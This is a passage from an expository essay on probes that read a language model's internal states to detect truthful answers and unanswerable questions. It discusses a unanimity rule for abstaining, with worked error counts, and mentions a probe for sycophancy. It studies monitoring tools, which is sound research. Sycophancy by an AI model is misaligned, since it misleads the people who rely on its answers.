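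A separate detector could also screen out unsuitable questions before they reach the probes. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested probes for unanswerable questions in six open models. Probes trained on maths problems with a missing quantity worked on another set of such problems, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.97. Probes trained on questions whose answers nobody knows were close to chance on one of the maths sets. The detector thus has the same difficulty as the truth probes, because it works on the kind of gap its builder had labels for and may fail on others. When a single probe decided whether the model should ask for more information in a conversation, the final results were not reliably better than without the probe.

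### A safeguard or a guarantee

Part of the case for abstaining holds even if all the labels were wrong and no probe on the list tracks the truth. The learner answers only when every survivor gives the same answer, so whenever it is wrong, every survivor is wrong too. It therefore makes no more mistakes than the best survivor would alone. Suppose B misclassifies 140 of 500 statements and C misclassifies 90, including 30 that both get wrong. Under the unanimity rule, the learner abstains on the 170 statements where B and C disagree and makes 30 mistakes on the other 330, and the builder doesn't have to know that C is the better probe.

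The comparison concerns the number of mistakes, not the error rate among answers. Suppose that, out of 500 statements, B gets 140 wrong, C gets 100 wrong, and 95 of these mistakes are shared. The rule then answers the 450 statements on which B and C agree and gets 21 percent of them wrong, while C alone answers all 500 and gets 20 percent wrong. Abstaining helps little when the probes share most of their errors, which may well happen if the builder fitted them all to the same easy labels.

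The promise of no wrong answers, however, requires a probe that is right about every hard statement, and the builder is trying to find out whether one exists. Ying and colleagues could confirm that a general direction worked on sycophancy because they had labels for sycophancy. No comparable test is possible for statements that nobody can check. Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method may then go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically. A builder could argue on other grounds that a correct probe exists, perhaps from an understanding of how the model computes its answers, but more easy labels don't provide those grounds.

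How much the guarantee matters depends on what the builder would do without the unanimity rule. If the builder would trust one probe on every statement, the rule can only remove mistakes, though it leaves some questions unanswered. If the builder would keep a person in charge of the decision, the guarantee is needed, because a unanimous answer would have to be good enough to replace that person's judgement.
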